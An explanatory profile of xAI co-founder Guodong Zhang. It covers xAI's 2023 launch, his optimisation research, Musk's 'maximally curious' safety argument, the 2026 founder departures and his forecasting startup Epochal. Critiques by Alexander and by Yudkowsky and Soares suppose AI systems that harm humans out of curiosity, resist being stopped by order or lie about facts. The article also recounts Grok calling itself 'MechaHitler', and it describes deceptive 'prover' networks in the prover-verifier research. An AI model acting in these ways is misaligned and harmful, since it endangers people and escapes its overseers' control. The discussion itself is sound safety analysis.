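# Guodong Zhang at xAI: the July 2023 launch and his public remarks

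## Who is Guodong Zhang, and what was his place among xAI's founders?

Guodong Zhang is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk announced on 12 July 2023. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026. Zhang earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto, where he studied how neural networks learn. At xAI he eventually led work on Grok, the company's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. He left in March 2026 and launched a forecasting company, Epochal, that November with two other xAI co-founders.

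Zhang has said little in public about the dangers of AI, and his remarks are of interest mainly because of the position he held when he made them. Musk presented xAI's mission as itself a route to safe AI. BTW Media reported his view that a "maximally curious" AI would side with humanity because humanity is so interesting. Zhang was one of the small group of people who would have to build that AI. He had also spoken about safety before he joined. *The future of AI is in good hands* (Goldberg, 2023), published less than six weeks before the launch, includes an interview on his graduation in which he called AI safety "one of the most important and impactful problems we face today".

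### The announcement of 12 July 2023

xAI introduced itself with a short web page. In xAI's *Understand the Universe* (2023), the company gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe" and invited the public to question the team two days later in the launch Space, a live audio discussion on Twitter. On paper the company was already four months old. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, had incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March, according to Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. That same month Musk had joined a public call for developers to pause the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI board member who had co-founded a competing startup, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at the combination.

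The website listed twelve people, all men. Besides Musk and Zhang, Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk forms xAI, his answer to OpenAI and probably ChatGPT* (2023) named Jimmy Ba, Igor Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Kyle Kosic, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Yuhuai (Tony) Wu and Greg Yang. Most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory; Metz and McBride put Szegedy, Babuschkin, Dai, Wu and Pohlen in that group. Fortune (2023) noted in a survey of xAI's staff that November that Yang had spent five years at Microsoft's research arm and Kosic came from OpenAI. Zhang and Ba came from the University of Toronto, where Ba was an assistant professor and took leave to join xAI.

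xAI had twelve founders counting Musk and eleven without him. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Launches Another Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI* described him as joined by eleven others, and later reports on departures mostly use eleven, since Musk is the one who stayed. Some reports mix the two counts. Value the Markets' *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO* described the founding team as shrinking from twelve to two, counting Musk in the first number but not the second.

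Much of the announcement was a list of credentials, claimed for the team as a whole:

- Widely used methods: the Adam optimiser (a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training), batch normalisation and layer normalisation (which keep the signals inside a network within a stable range), and the discovery of adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network err).
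- Newer techniques and analyses: Transformer-XL, autoformalisation, the Memorizing Transformer, batch size scaling and μTransfer.
- Large systems that members had worked on or led: AlphaStar, AlphaCode, Inception, Minerva, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

xAI attached no names to any of these. Some are easy to assign. Ba co-wrote the 2014 Adam paper, which Metz and McBride described as the most-cited in the field, with 95,460 citations at the time. Zhang's likeliest contribution is the item on batch size, the number of training examples a network processes before each adjustment, because he was first author of a 2019 paper on that subject. That is an inference from his publications. On this evidence he was a strong specialist, less well known than Ba or Szegedy.

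The announcement also named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had warned of existential danger from AI. Metz and McBride reported that the Center had released a cautionary letter earlier that year, signed by the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI. xAI wrote only that Hendrycks advised the team and did not describe his duties. The word "safety" appears once in the announcement, in the Center's name. Hendrycks is usually assumed to be xAI's safety adviser, which is a fair reading given his background.

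### Toronto, DeepMind and the earlier research

Zhang told Goldberg that the University of Toronto was an obvious choice because of its lead in deep learning; the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had inspired him to apply. His adviser was Roger Grosse. The bibliographic entry *Guodong Zhang* lists his 2023 thesis, *Deep Learning Dynamics: From Minimization to Games*, and at least 21 papers between 2018 and 2023. Most of them concern optimisation, which means adjusting a network's parameters during training to reduce its errors. Others concern whether a network can estimate its own uncertainty. On his University of Toronto homepage, Zhang described his focus as "training, tuning, and aligning large language models", where aligning means making a model act as people intend.

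*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) is a fair example of the work. Very deep networks are hard to train, so engineers usually add normalisation layers and shortcut connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged. Zhang and his colleagues looked for a way to do without both. They tracked c, the cosine similarity between the vectors that two different inputs produce at each layer. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A layer turns c into a new value C(c), so three identical layers turn it into C(C(C(c))). With ReLU, a common activation function, this value approaches 1 as layers are added. The untrained network then responds to every input in nearly the same way, which makes it hard to train.

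The remedy uses a rescaled version of the "leaky" ReLU, φ(x) = max{x, 0} + α·min{x, 0}, which lets some of the negative signal through. Zhang and his co-authors choose the slope α to fit the network's depth, so that two inputs with similarity 0 leave the network with a fixed similarity η, well below 1. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a 50-layer network of this kind nearly matched the accuracy of its counterpart with shortcuts. Szegedy and Ba, who were both at xAI with Zhang a year later, had each co-written one of the papers that introduced the normalisation layers he was trying to remove.

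Zhang had closer ties than that to two of the other founders. He had already published with Ba, and Wu was a co-author on his paper closest to AI safety, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a game between a powerful but untrusted "prover" network and a weaker, trusted "verifier". The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong, while the verifier is rewarded only for answering correctly. The researchers proved that the game's equilibria give reliable checking if the verifier must fix its strategy first, before it sees the problem. On two algorithmic tasks, their verifiers learned to use a prover's messages without being misled by deceptive ones, while verifiers trained only with helpful provers were easy to fool.

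Later papers have built on the idea. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the game to language models and added a "sneaky" prover that tries to pass off wrong solutions as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the prover's job between a fixed model that solves the problem and a second model that translates the solution into a form the verifier can check. It is hard to say how much of the original idea was Zhang's. He was the second of four authors on the original paper, which lists Cem Anil and Grosse as the contacts for correspondence.

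Accounts of his time at DeepMind differ. Metz and McBride described him as an academic whose CV listed an internship there. Fortune called him a former DeepMind research scientist and a former research intern at Google Brain, another Google AI group. Zhang himself said in the launch Space that he had led optimisation on a DeepMind project. These statements can all be true, since a doctoral student may start as an intern and return as staff. Both of his co-authors on the 2022 paper were at DeepMind, and the code is in DeepMind's public repository, which shows that he had a working relationship with the company. But Zhang listed only the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, as his own affiliations, and the publication list on his homepage includes no paper from a large DeepMind project. The evidence for his leading role is therefore his own statement,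 though nothing in his record makes it implausible.

### From technical staff to team leader

In November 2023 Fortune listed Zhang as a member of the technical staff and founding team, a title that put him level with several researchers who were not founders. By early 2026 he was running products. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) described him as the co-founder who oversaw image generation, which at xAI meant Grok Imagine, the image and video generator that later became publicly controversial. Value the Markets, a much weaker source, said he led the team that built coding tools.

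The fullest and most flattering description of Zhang's role comes from Leiphone's *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」*, a Chinese trade-press article from the week Epochal launched. It credited him with leading both Grok Code and Grok Imagine, being in charge of pre-training and post-training across the Grok models, and having a direct line to Musk. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Post-training shapes how the finished model behaves, and it is where developers usually teach a model what to refuse. If Leiphone is right, Zhang had authority over a stage that matters a good deal for safety. But an admiring profile of a founder in launch week is weak evidence for the whole claim, and Bloomberg Law's narrower description is safer to rely on.

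Zhang is not in charge of safety in any of these accounts. According to the technology site Vucense, Ba directed xAI's research and safety efforts until he resigned in February 2026. So Zhang could speak with authority about how xAI trained its models and built its products, but his position did not make him the company's spokesman on risk.

### The departures of 2026

Zhang announced on 12 March 2026 that he had left xAI, Bloomberg Law reported. Haotian Liu, who had worked closely with him, also left. The same day, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

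The reported reason for Zhang's resignation comes from Musk's side. According to Value the Markets, frustration with the coding division had been growing, and Zhang resigned after Musk pointed to coding problems within Zhang's responsibilities. This account is second-hand, from a site that mostly covers shares, and should not be treated as Zhang's own explanation, but it fits the timing of Musk's post.

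Zhang was the ninth of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave xAI. Kosic had returned to OpenAI. Szegedy left in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, according to SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus*. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) reported that Yang stepped down in January 2026 after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, which he said had surfaced when he pushed himself "hard building xAI". Wu announced his exit on 10 February and Ba resigned within a day, reportedly amid tension over demands for better model performance. Pohlen left later that month, and Dai shortly before Zhang.

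That left two co-founders, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 16 March in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*. Kroiss told colleagues on 27 March that he was leaving, according to Vucense's chronology, and Nordeen, who had come from Tesla, left the next day. In November, Constantin (2026) confirmed in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* that all of Musk's co-founders had gone. The reported reasons for these exits are illness, new ventures and pressure over performance. None of the reports links Zhang's departure to a disagreement about safety.

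## What did Zhang and his colleagues say at the launch, and did the mission amount to a safety plan?

The launch Space, on Friday 14 July 2023, ran for about 90 minutes. The Reuters report, published by SCMP as *Elon Musk says xAI aims to ‘understand the universe’*, called it "often meandering". Musk did most of the talking. His eleven co-founders introduced themselves in turn, and Zhang, who went ninth, spoke about 160 words.

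### Zhang's introduction

Readwise hosts a machine-generated transcript of the whole event. It is least accurate where Zhang speaks, and it gives his name as "Squadron". He is still easy to identify, because this speaker mentions a doctorate from Toronto and the other ten co-founders all appear under recognisable names. The forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* includes a summary of the event that it attributes to xAI, but the summary leaves out Zhang's remarks, so it can't be used to check the doubtful phrases.

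| Words in the transcript | Probable reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "life-to-know-know work training" | large neural network training | Fairly high |
| "a team mine" | DeepMind | High |
| "German projects" | Perhaps Gemini, Google's family of AI models | A guess |
| "that a polity for humanity" | a net positive for humanity | Fairly high |
| "how they skills" | how they scale | High |

Zhang began by saying that he trained large neural networks and would continue to do so at xAI, and that he had previously led "the optimization part" of a project at DeepMind. If the project was Gemini, that would help explain why his publication list at the time included no paper from it, since Google did not release the first Gemini models until December 2023.

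He then called AI "clearly the defining technology for our generation" and said it was important "for us to make sure" that it turned out well for humanity. That was the closest he came to discussing risk. He evidently thought AI could turn out badly, since he saw a need to make sure it didn't, but he did not say how. He could have meant misuse, accidents, lost jobs or an AI that escapes human control. If "net positive" is the right reading, it is a fairly low standard, because a technology can do a great deal of harm and still meet it.

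Zhang hoped to build good models at xAI and also to "understand how they behave" and how they scale. This could describe safety research, since a developer who understands a model's behaviour can better predict when it will go wrong. It also describes the work Zhang had been doing for years. His thesis was about how networks learn, and people who study scaling mostly want to know how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. He probably did not separate safety research from this work. He also wanted to use the models "to solve some of the hardest problems humanity has", which fits xAI's mission, although he did not mention curiosity or truth-seeking.

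Zhang did not use the word "safety" when he introduced himself at the launch, although he had stressed it in his graduation interview a few weeks earlier. Little can be concluded from this, because the introductions were short and Musk had interrupted an earlier one to ask people to mention their achievements, "basically bragging a little". Zhang may also have spoken again in the discussion that followed, where the transcript does not name most of the speakers.

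### What the other founders said about risk

Most of the other introductions were about what AI could do. Babuschkin, a physicist by training, wanted to advance knowledge of the universe. Szegedy and Wu wanted an AI as good at mathematics as any human. Pohlen hoped to bring AI's benefits to everyone, and Yang wanted to build "something smarter than myself". Apart from Zhang, only Kosic suggested that anything could go wrong, and only Kosic used the word "safety".

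McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, quoted Kosic as saying that the biggest danger with AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". He reasoned that training the largest models takes so much capital that the incentives of the companies doing it may diverge from everyone else's interests. He saw competition as the remedy and expected xAI to provide some. Musk agreed, saying that competition "makes companies honest".

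Musk had already tried this remedy once, and by his own account it had gone wrong. He said he had helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, after Larry Page, Google's co-founder, failed to take AI safety seriously enough and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. In his view, OpenAI then became closed and profit-driven, and he hoped xAI would not turn out even worse. Competition also does nothing about the danger Musk talked about most, an AI that fails to do what its own developer wants.

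A more technical idea came up late in the discussion, after someone asked Musk about regulation. A founder not named in the transcript said that aerospace engineers probably could not build a safe rocket "if they don't understand how it works", and that xAI would take the same approach in its "safety plans". The founder said the plans would change as AI advanced and its risks changed. Nothing in the transcript identifies the speaker as Zhang. He had talked about understanding models, but several of his colleagues had talked about understanding as well.

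The comparison is good up to a point. Engineers can test a rocket's parts separately and know what each is for, while a neural network's developers set up a training process and then have to work out what it has produced. The speaker acknowledged the difficulty, calling understanding the inner workings of advanced AI "probably the most ambitious project out there". But nobody said what xAI would measure, or what it would do if it failed to understand a model it had built.

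### Musk's case for maximal curiosity

Musk presented his own proposal as a theory of safety. He wanted xAI to build an AGI whose purpose was to understand the universe, and he thought the safest such AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". With one unspoken assumption filled in, the argument runs:

1. xAI trains an AI to shrink the gap between what it believes and what is actually true.
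2. An AI with that goal values interesting things, because they have the most to teach it. (Musk did not say this, but the argument needs it.)
3. Humanity is much more interesting than its absence. Musk said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity put together, and that Mars, which he loves, was much less interesting than Earth with people on it.
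4. A superintelligent AI will therefore want humanity to continue.

The best-known version of the conclusion is that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity". Musk most likely said this two days before the launch, in a Space he held that Wednesday, which one of the founders mentioned at the launch. Fortune placed the phrase in "July's Twitter Spaces talk", which readers usually take to mean the launch Space, but it does not appear in Readwise's transcript. *Elon Starts another Company* (2023), a forum thread, quotes it from a Reuters article dated 12 July. In the same Reuters quotation, Musk described the idea as "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint", which is much more modest than the way people usually repeat it.

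Musk also argued against the obvious alternative of giving an AI moral rules. One problem is whose morality to choose. Another is what he called inversion, or the "Waluigi problem", after the malicious opposite of Nintendo's hero Luigi. Suppose that training pushes a model's behaviour in some direction *v*, such as towards honesty and kindness. The model now contains a detailed description of *v*, so someone could get the opposite character, −*v*, just by flipping the sign.

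Musk believed that truth could not be inverted this way. He said that physics is simply true and that "there's not like not physics", so an AI that sticks to reality has nothing to invert. He also warned against deception, using an example from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to take the crew to a monolith but also to hide it from them, so it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concluded that developers should not force an AI to lie, and he counted training it to be "politically correct" as doing so.

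Musk did not expect curiosity alone to make AI safe. He also wanted a regulator to act as a referee, and saw value in an industry body like the Motion Picture Association. The regulator would begin by studying the technology, then propose rules, seek broad agreement and give companies time to comply. He thought AGI would arrive around 2029, give or take a year, and that a delay of six to twelve months to make it safe would be "not a big deal". In his experience at Tesla and SpaceX, regulators helped mainly because engineers who had to justify their decisions to somebody thought harder about them. He had also made the case for regulation to officials in China, telling them that a digital superintelligence could end up in charge there.

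The most concrete safety measure in the discussion was for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, rather than for xAI's models. Musk said that Optimus must have a local off switch fixed in its hardware, which no update from the internet could change. He pointed out that a dangerous robot, unlike a car, can follow a person up the stairs. He did not describe an equivalent switch for a superintelligence.

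### The objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered three days later in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the idea and agreed that there was something "creepy" about programming one culture's morality into an AI. But he thought the plan would not work, and that the result would be bad if it did.

He begins his case for the bad result with fruit flies, which fascinate many scientists but rarely benefit from the interest. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might study human happiness until it had learned enough and then move on, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats. It might decide that dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest was more efficient than keeping a whole civilisation going. Or it might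 come to prefer a species it had designed itself.

That last possibility weakens Musk's argument the most, because it shows that Mars is the wrong comparison. An AI with the power to decide humanity's future would have more options than keeping people or leaving bare rock. It could use the same matter and energy for anything it was able to build, and Musk gave no reason to think that people would be the most interesting of those options.

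The other objection is that developers shape an AI's goals mainly by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Alexander imagined rewarding an AI for every act that looked curious, until it was uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might have learned to be curious in the ordinary sense, but it would pass the same tests in training if it had learned either of two other goals. One is to maximise its knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system, which it would do best by destroying the solar system, because an empty one would leave no positions uncertain. The other is to seek complexity as information theory defines it. By most such measures random noise is more complex than people are, because noise can't be described more briefly than by writing all of it out.

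Alexander said that every AI company has this problem, but he thought Musk's choice of goal made it worse in one respect. If a company trains an AI to follow orders and then orders it to be curious, it can still say "Stop!" when the AI starts doing something terrible. If curiosity is the AI's basic goal, the company may not be able to stop it with an order.

Alexander replied that there was little evidence for inversion. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and in his experience it refused to say anything good about Hitler and never flipped into enthusiasm. One man's experience with a 2023 chatbot cannot rule the effect out. His better reply, which does not depend on the evidence, is that if a goal can flip, so can curiosity, and the result would be an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to people. Musk's point about physics does not answer this, because he confuses facts with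 an attitude to facts. Nobody can invert the law of gravity, but an AI that knows the law can still lie about it, and knowing more would make it better at lying.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case two years later in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they wrote that the truth-seeking plan had already misfired because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. Their main example was Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. They also argued that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would have better uses for the resources that keep people alive, because free and happy people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

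Grok's behaviour is decent evidence that xAI could not steer its model precisely. It is weaker evidence about maximal curiosity, since the immediate cause was an instruction to a chatbot, and nobody had shown that Grok was especially curious. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Musk called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated", blamed the underlying model, and proposed training new versions on cleaner data. That response addresses what a model learns to say but leaves open both of Alexander's questions, which are what the model ends up wanting and whether people would be safe if it wanted the right thing.

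Some of what Musk said holds up well. His warning against training an AI to deceive is sensible whatever one thinks of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies' efforts to avoid offence produce evasive answers and may produce biased ones, and the case for regulation does not depend on the curiosity argument. That argument has two gaps. An AI that finds people interesting need not treat them well, and rewarding curious behaviour need not produce a curious AI. The mission was therefore a hope about which goal would be safe. A plan would also have needed a way to check whether an AI had acquired that goal, and something to do if it had not. The founder who talked about rockets was at least pointing towards such a check. The company was only four months old, though, and Alexander allowed that he might be criticising a first draft.

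### Musk's test for AGI

Musk also proposed a threshold for AGI during the Space. He said humans have solved many fundamental questions, so a computer that has not solved even one is not as good as humans. His example was a famous open problem in mathematics: "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution? I don't see it."

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers, and states that, apart from a known set of "trivial" cases, ζ(s) equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. This matters because the zeros determine how the primes are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a simple estimate, which is about as regular as the primes could be.

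Anthropic's Claude proved it in November 2026, working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

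*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. By his account, he brought together two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right version of the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude, which belonged to one of xAI's rivals, did not quite do this alone, but it did most of what Musk had asked of a computer, well before 2029.

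"Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", Musk posted on 22 November, as quoted in GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026), he also said that many theorems depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true, and that the proof lets mathematicians drop this condition. In 2023 he had called solving such a problem "one key threshold" for AGI, which doesn't imply that any AI that solves one is an AGI, but by 2026 he was treating a solution as more than enough to qualify.

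Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and argued that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. One of xAI's founders had described a similar route in the launch Space. The team would start with mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof automatically, and then try to extend the ability to "fuzzier areas". One of those areas is whether an AI cares about people in the way its developers intended, which no tool can verify the way Lean verifies a proof.

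## What has Zhang said about progress, scaling and compute?

In the launch Space, Zhang said he wanted to understand how models scale, meaning how they improve with more compute, data and size. He left others to explain what xAI would do about it.

### The strategy in the launch Space

Igor Babuschkin said that in all his earlier projects, compute per person had been an important sign of how successful the project would be. He said xAI would therefore keep its team small and expert, and give people plenty of chips and the freedom to try out their ideas. The transcript does not name him here, but later speakers credit the remark to "Igor". One of them, a founder also unnamed in the transcript, added that researchers should be able to run large experiments "relatively unconstrained".

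Musk, identifiable by his references to Tesla, thought the industry was using too much compute for what it got. He said that 10 megawatts of chips could not write a better novel than a good human, whose higher brain functions use about 10 watts, a gap of six orders of magnitude. He attributed two of those orders to the difference between a transistor and a synapse, and said the other four showed that the field was missing something big. The comparison is loose, because a cluster of that size can serve many people at once. Even so, he said xAI would use "heavy compute" and would not try to solve AGI on a laptop, though he expected to need less brute force as the team came to understand the problem better. He said the answer at Tesla had turned out to be much simpler than the engineers had assumed.

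Musk also expected the 2023 chip shortage to give way to a shortage of voltage transformers in about a year, and then to a shortage of electricity, so he thought the figure to watch was useful compute per unit of energy. He expected data to run short as well. He pointed to DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which only played against itself, beat it 100 to 0. (Musk called the winner AlphaZero, which is the name of a later program.) He thought the path to AGI was similar, with an AI producing and assessing its own material.

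xAI certainly kept the part about heavy compute. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article on the model's release, the company spent at least ten times as much processing on Grok 3's pre-training as on Grok 2's, using infrastructure that included 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This does not refute Musk's prediction about brute force, since a company can get more from each chip and still buy more chips. It does suggest that better understanding had not reduced xAI's appetite for them. None of this is evidence of what Zhang thought, although he was one of the people with the chips.

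### Zhang's posts

Only a few of Zhang's posts as @Guodzh have a known text and date, and all of them come from after he left xAI. They are a June 2026 post about who drove Grok Imagine and his statements at the launch of Epochal that November. None covers the Grok releases, hiring or Colossus, xAI's giant data centre in Tennessee, so they don't show what he thought about those subjects when he worked on them.

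An online tracker gives a rough idea of the rest of his posts. As of June 2026, it had automatically sorted 199 of them into eight topics, none of which was called safety. About 37% were under optimisation, 22% under large-scale training, and 13% each under xAI and Grok.

The sorting doesn't rule out that Zhang posted about safety. The four named topics account for about 85% of the posts, which leaves some 30 posts for the other four. If he had written three or four posts about safety, software of this kind might well have filed them under "xAI" or "Grok" instead of creating a ninth topic. The labels are also vague, since "Optimisation" could cover a research paper, a faster piece of code or a joke about either. Nor do the percentages show what the posts said. A post praising larger models and one doubting them would both count as large-scale training. At most, the figures show that he probably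 posted mainly about technical work, as one would expect from his career.

### Why optimisation matters to scaling

Zhang's research gives a much better idea of how he approached scaling than the tracker does. His 2019 paper on batch size, *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, is about whether doubling the number of chips training a model halves the training time.

The usual way to use more chips is to increase the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Each chip takes a share of the batch, so twice the chips can handle twice the batch in about the same time. A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which way to adjust the parameters, but this saves time only if unreliable estimates were slowing the training down.

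Zhang and his co-authors studied this with a noisy quadratic model, a simplified version of training that is easy to solve. Take one parameter θ, whose best value is 0, and let the loss (the measure of error) be ½hθ², where h is the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises. At each step the training method estimates the slope hθ from a batch of B examples. The estimate contains random noise, with variance c for a single example and c/B for the average over a batch. With learning rate a, which sets the size of the steps, the update is

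θ → (1 − ah)θ − a × noise

The first term shrinks the error and the second puts some back. Eventually the two balance. If V is the variance of θ at that point, then V = (1 − ah)²V + a²c/B, which gives V = ac/(Bh(2 − ah)). Multiplying by ½h gives the level at which the average loss settles:

floor = ac / (2B(2 − ah))

Before that, the average loss after t steps is (1 − ah)²ᵗ times the starting loss, plus (1 − (1 − ah)²ᵗ) times the floor. The batch size B affects the floor but not the factor (1 − ah)²ᵗ, which determines how fast the loss falls.

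Here are the results for h = c = 1, a = 0.5 and a starting loss of 10:

| Steps taken | Loss with B = 1 | Loss with B = 2 | Loss with B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Floor | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.0002 |

Doubling the batch from 1 to 2 halves the floor but barely changes the first two steps. A batch of 1 takes four steps to get the loss below 0.25, and a batch of 2 takes three. A batch of 1,000 also takes three, so the other 998 examples per step save no time.

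This example keeps the learning rate fixed, which makes large batches look slightly worse than they are. When the batch size and learning rate are both small, engineers can double them together. The floor stays about the same and the descent takes about half as many steps, so twice as many chips roughly halve the time. This works until the steps become too large for the parameter with the steepest curve and training starts to overshoot. A real network has a very large number of parameters, some on steep curves and some on nearly flat ones. If the steep ones limit the learning rate a to 0.5, a direction with h = 0.01 loses only about 1% of its error per step, however many chips the company buys.

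A better training method can help with that. Some methods take larger steps in flat directions and smaller steps in steep ones. Zhang and his co-authors tested two of these on real networks: Ba's Adam and a more elaborate method called K-FAC. Both could make good use of much larger batches than standard gradient descent with momentum could. The choice of method therefore partly determines how many chips are worth having, which makes people who understand optimisation valuable to a company that has just bought 200,000 chips. Musk's hope of needing less brute force fits this work reasonably well, though he did not mention the research. The result concerns how quickly a given model trains. It does not settle how good a larger model would be, which is what arguments about scaling are usually about.

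According to 量子位's *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Zhang said in his graduation interview that Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories had used his research in training their models.

### Epochal and the case for prediction

Zhang gave his clearest public position on AI progress when he, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss launched their company, Epochal, on 24 November 2026. In his launch statement, as 量子位 quotes it, he wrote that he and his colleagues believed in vertical integration and in a small team with a single goal. Babuschkin had said something similar at xAI three years earlier, except for the emphasis on compute. Zhang is Epochal's chief executive. He invested $100 million of his own money, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin cites, and the company has named no other investors.

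Epochal's main claim is that the ability to predict the future is the best measure of intelligence, because prediction requires a deep understanding of the real world. In *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 also quotes the company as saying that superhuman forecasting will reshape almost every industry, since every decision is a prediction. Epochal plans to build a frontier model that helps people make decisions.

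The founders think that today's models have been trained on nearly everything written but have almost no experience of events as they unfold. A model learns about an election from texts that already include the result, whereas a person has to choose before knowing it. Leiphone explained that programming models improved quickly because a computer can test new code immediately. A forecast may take months or years to check. Epochal's solution is to use past events, whose results are already known, an idea it calls time as the universal verifier. This is another way to reach the "fuzzier areas" that one of xAI's founders had mentioned in the launch Space.

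Its first product, Time Portal, lets an AI agent use the internet as it was at a chosen moment since 1996. Epochal built it in 90 days, and Zhang called it a "warm-up project". It covers more than a trillion pages and has three parts:

- Search finds only pages that existed at the chosen moment.
- Fetch returns the last version of a page from before that moment. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old pages, returns the nearest version, which may be slightly later. Epochal gives an example in which the nearest version is 72 seconds too late, which would be enough to give away a lottery draw.
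- The sandbox is a Linux machine with its clock, software and downloads set to the same date. Without it, an agent could find out the real date with a single command.

Constantin noted that Epochal had not explained how it collected the archive or whether it had licensed the pages.

None of this removes what a model learned in training. Leiphone said Time Portal has still not solved this problem, because a question about the 2008 financial crisis mostly tests a model's memory. The sandbox does not help much, since a model that has learned about the 2020 pandemic has evidence that a clock set to 2008 is wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, with training data up to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge when researchers gave it questions from October 2025. For a model like that, less than one year of the 30-year archive is completely free of this problem. The rest may still be useful for obscure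 events that the model never memorised, or for a new model trained only on old text.

### The test on 347 questions

Epochal tested Time Portal on 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet on future events. Agents first answered using the live internet, before the outcomes were known. A few weeks later, when the outcomes were known, agents answered the same questions again under three conditions. Epochal then calculated the correlation between the new and original errors on each question. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

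With Time Portal set to the moment of the original forecast, the correlation was 0.98. With today's internet it was 0.16, because the agents looked up the answers and their errors nearly vanished. With no internet it was 0.49, which is a useful baseline. Errors match to some extent even when agents can't look anything up, presumably because some questions are hard either way.

A correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that agents had much the same information in the replay as on the live web, but it does not measure accuracy. If a forecaster gave a 10% chance to events that happened and 90% to events that didn't, and repeated every forecast in the replay, the errors would match perfectly but the forecasts would be terrible. The correlation would also be 1 if leaked information had cut every error in half, so Epochal would need to report the average errors too. The press accounts do not include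 these averages for either the live run or the Time Portal replay. The company ran the test itself, on questions only a few weeks old, and the result is weak evidence of how faithful the archive is for 1998.

### Superhuman forecasting and its risks

Superhuman forecasting is a plausible goal. Five days before the launch, Alexander (2026), the blogger who had criticised xAI's safety plan in 2023, wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters already equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Most of these systems came from specialised companies such as FutureSearch and Mantic, and he thought general models like ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind. Epochal is therefore entering a field where others are ahead, and so far it has shown only a training environment.

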